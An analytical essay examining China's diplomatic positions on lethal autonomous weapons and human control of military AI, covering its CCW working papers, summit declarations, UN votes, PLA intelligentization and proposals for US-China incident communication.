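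Mako's article criticizes the position that China's diplomats defend in Geneva and does not discuss the Ministry of National Defense (MND) or its spokespersons. Criticism of the spokespersons' own answers seems to be scarce, and criticism of the policy applies to them only as far as they use the same phrases. But anyone can check the transcripts to test the complaint that they talk about American forces and hardly ever about the PLA.

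### Five tests for a banned weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which its diplomats submitted to the CCW's expert group, proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The table applies the paper's five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon to two versions of the hypothetical radar-hunting drone, one that an operator can call back at any point and one that has no radio link, so nobody can reach it after launch.

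| Characteristic | China's explanation | Drone with recall | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably not | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only listed signals | No |
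| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

The proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. Where China lists the characteristics, it writes that they "should include but not limited to" these five, and does not say how many a weapon must have. But in the next paragraph it suggests a legal ban, modeled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Mako calls this a "remarkably narrow" line, which seems right, since even the drone that nobody can stop has only three of the five.

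Probably no army would want a weapon with all five features. Such a weapon would kill anyone it encountered, presumably including the troops who launched it, and nobody could switch it off. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between civilians and combatants, so a government that accepted this ban would give up almost nothing it could lawfully use.

Mako says less about China's standard for acceptable weapons, which is more demanding. China wrote that these weapons are "always under human control". It explained that this means people can use them safely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the laws of war. This is probably the closest China has come to defining human control. The drone without a link does not meet this standard, because nobody can suspend its attack. It falls between the weapons China would ban and those it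 would accept, and China did not explain what states should do about such weapons.

The drone that can be recalled could pass if it can tell an enemy radar from an airport's and breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact. If it didn't break off, nobody could suspend the attack while the enemy was jamming the link.

Under China's own definition, then, someone must be able to stop the weapon, but nobody has to approve the target. Mako similarly argues that the Geneva statements fit a supervisor watching the machine better than an operator approving each strike. The spokespersons have never gone even as far as the 2022 definition. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for a CCW meeting that November, repeats "people-centered" and "AI for good" but adds no test of control.

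China could fairly reply that hardly anyone else has defined control either. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 most states in the Geneva talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most also agreed that the amount of control a lawful attack needs depends on the circumstances, so they did not insist on approval of every target. The United States argued that control and judgment are useful guidance but not existing legal requirements.

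China also asked in 2022 for "more specific evaluation criteria" on autonomy and evolution, which suggests that the five tests were an opening position. But Mako found the threshold unchanged through the 2025 talks.

China has also tried to keep the scope of the talks narrow. According to Bruun and colleagues, it was one of a few states, along with Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on describing the weapons under discussion as "lethal". Most states wanted to drop the word, partly because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. China applies the word to any autonomous platform that carries a lethal payload, which includes the radar-hunting drone. But it also wants the experts to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, which might lead to more lenient treatment of such a drone.

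### The declarations and the votes

China supports human control at international summits but has declined to sign the two later declarations that other countries agreed at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which are held outside the United Nations. It endorsed only the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023.

At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign. Xi accepted human control of nuclear decisions in Lima two months later, so China probably did not object to the principle. But "all actions" could include the early-warning and targeting work that the Lima statement leaves out.

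The next summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep relevant weapon systems under human control. Geopolitechs, which published the ministry's account of the speech in English, also cites a report by Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the summit's declaration; neither China nor the United States did.

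*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists China with Israel, Russia and the United States among the military powers that refused to sign, and warns of an escalating spiral if countries use autonomous weapons without shared limits. It also quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who cautions that negotiations on military AI may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A declaration that the leading military powers have not signed is open to that objection, however it is worded.

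The Foreign Ministry's account of Li's speech gives no reason for not signing. Jin offers several, but these are a journalist's interpretation. Jin writes that China doubted the vague language about "responsible use", saw nothing in the declaration to offset the advantage of countries that had developed military AI early, and feared that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance. Because China is catching up quickly, it also wants room to develop and deploy military AI without what Jin calls "unreasonable rules". Jin adds that compliance is so hard to verify that each power suspects the other would cheat.

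The complaint about vagueness is hard to take at face value, because one of China's own principles, "AI for good", is also vague. The wish for room to catch up is more believable. It also resembles the motive Jin attributes to Washington, which is to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy. A country that is behind can ask the leader to slow down without contradicting itself, but it should not expect the leader to mistake the request for disinterested concern about ethics.

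China's better defense is that it wants rules made at the UN, where all states take part. Its votes there only partly support this. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China is not among the states that Bruun and colleagues list as opposing it or abstaining. The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. The US delegation objected that the text might lead toward global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

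The Assembly also adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that day, by 164 votes to 6. China was one of 7 states that abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. China may have voted differently on the two resolutions because of their content. The one on military AI set up three days of informal exchanges, while the one on autonomous weapons called on CCW members to work toward completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

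China's stated preference for the CCW over other forums does not explain its abstention, because the resolution asked states to finish the work there. A more likely reason is the position Mako quotes from October 2025, when China told the UN that it supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on how to define the weapons and how broadly the rules should apply. China was also not among the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move toward negotiations based on the existing draft.

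Those negotiations have still not begun. The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. By the halfway point of the conference, 98 states had supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

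In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another during the last night because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to Russian opposition and gives 2028 as the target for developing rules.

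China does not appear to have blocked a treaty in November. But a government that wants to wait for better conditions doesn't need to block one while other governments are doing so, and the consensus rule that China favors made it easy for them to block it.

### Intelligentization and the missing rule

The spokespersons have not described any rule that limits what the PLA may do with AI weapons. In their defense, reporters mostly asked them about the United States. But when a journalist asked in July 2026 about China's own intentions, Jiang Bin talked mainly about civilian AI.

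The spokespersons have been more open about spending. On 10 March 2026, the day before Jiang's "Terminator" answer, Zhang Xiaogang of China's Ministry of National Defense listed four uses for that year's increase in the military budget. The first was to combine mechanization, "informatization" (networks and digital systems) and the new priority, intelligentization. The second included expanding new types of combat forces and preparing them for real fighting.

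The Global Times, the state-run newspaper that reported the announcement, asked the military commentator Zhang Junshe what it meant. Zhang said that the PLA had basically completed mechanization but had only just started on intelligentization, and that a few pieces of new equipment could not make up a fighting force. The newspaper added that the PLA had used uncrewed land, sea and air systems and anti-drone weapons in recent exercises. At the end of that year, during the exercise Justice Mission 2025, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released a short AI video of uncrewed systems operating in the air, on land, and on and under the water.

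A promotional video is evidence of what a command wants people to believe. The exercises are better evidence that the equipment exists, but they don't show how autonomous it is, since someone on shore may be steering an uncrewed boat the whole time.

The PLA's work on connecting its forces may matter more for human control than any single drone. Qi Weiguang, a naval delegate to the legislature, described a long-range patrol on which a large destroyer shared data in real time with air force early-warning aircraft, naval observation stations and the army's long-range weapons. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, highlight integration as the key to the PLA's intelligentization goals. In such a network, software could suggest targets to many weapons at once. Human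 control would then depend mostly on an officer in a command post with a list of suggestions and little time, even if every weapon had its own operator.

Qi Haotian, in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, goes further than Zhang Junshe, writing that AI is already "widely integrated" into the weapons and support systems of both China and the United States. Qi and Zhang may be using different standards, since a program that sorts reconnaissance photographs is AI but would hardly make an army "intelligentized". Neither identifies a Chinese weapon that attacks without human approval. Mako writes that China is developing many of the capabilities its proposed ban would not cover, but does not name such a weapon either.

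In A Coruña, Li Chijiang was more direct about China's own forces than the spokespersons have been when asked about AI. Li said that China would advance military intelligentization, would not engage in an AI arms race, and would keep its policy transparent. Outsiders can't easily check the promise about an arms race, because governments describe their own buildups as responses to someone else's. They could more easily check the promise of transparency by seeing whether China publishes the rule that its officers follow.

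China probably has no public regulation that binds the PLA's use of military AI. Qi had good reason to cite one, because the essay compares how the United States and China restrain their riskiest uses of military AI. Qi cites the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 for the United States, and the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2021 position paper and China's diplomacy at the UN for China. Qi calls the Chinese approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" but names no regulation that binds the PLA. The Central Military Commission may have an internal one.

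The American directive, as Qi describes it in June 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. "Appropriate" is as vague as anything in the Chinese papers, and Qi describes no requirement that an operator approve each target. But the directive assigns tasks to particular people at particular stages, and anyone can read it and ask whether the Pentagon complied. Journalists have no comparable Chinese text to question Jiang Bin about.

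China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 obliges it to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Mako writes that China offers "precious little visibility" into these reviews, and adds that other major powers are not very different.

The best reply to these criticisms is that an army can build military AI and still control it. The PLA could spend part of its larger budget on jam-resistant radio links, better cameras for operators, or software that warns them about a civilian radar. China's 2022 paper explicitly accepts weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" if people can suspend them. Zhang's announcement therefore does not contradict Jiang's warning a day later, but it makes the lack of a published rule more important, because the PLA plans to have many more systems that would need one.

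Chinese scholars mostly recommend communication between China and the United States. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Xiao Qian worries that one side will mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao also lists American export controls, investment screening and restrictions on Chinese firms. With those in place, Chinese officials are unlikely to volunteer details of PLA programs to Washington. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

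Qi's proposal is the most practical in the Tsinghua collection. Qi suggests a channel for incidents that would only establish whether a dangerous malfunction was real or faked and whether it was spreading, without trying to settle blame or resolve the crisis. Each side would quickly tell the other when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure it was of the cause, and what it was doing to contain the damage. In time, Qi thinks, the two might also share some of their methods for testing military AI. The channel would not require China to publish its rules. But if a Chinese drone attacked the wrong ship, the PLA officer who answered the call would need to know what the drone had been allowed to do by itself and who could still stop it.
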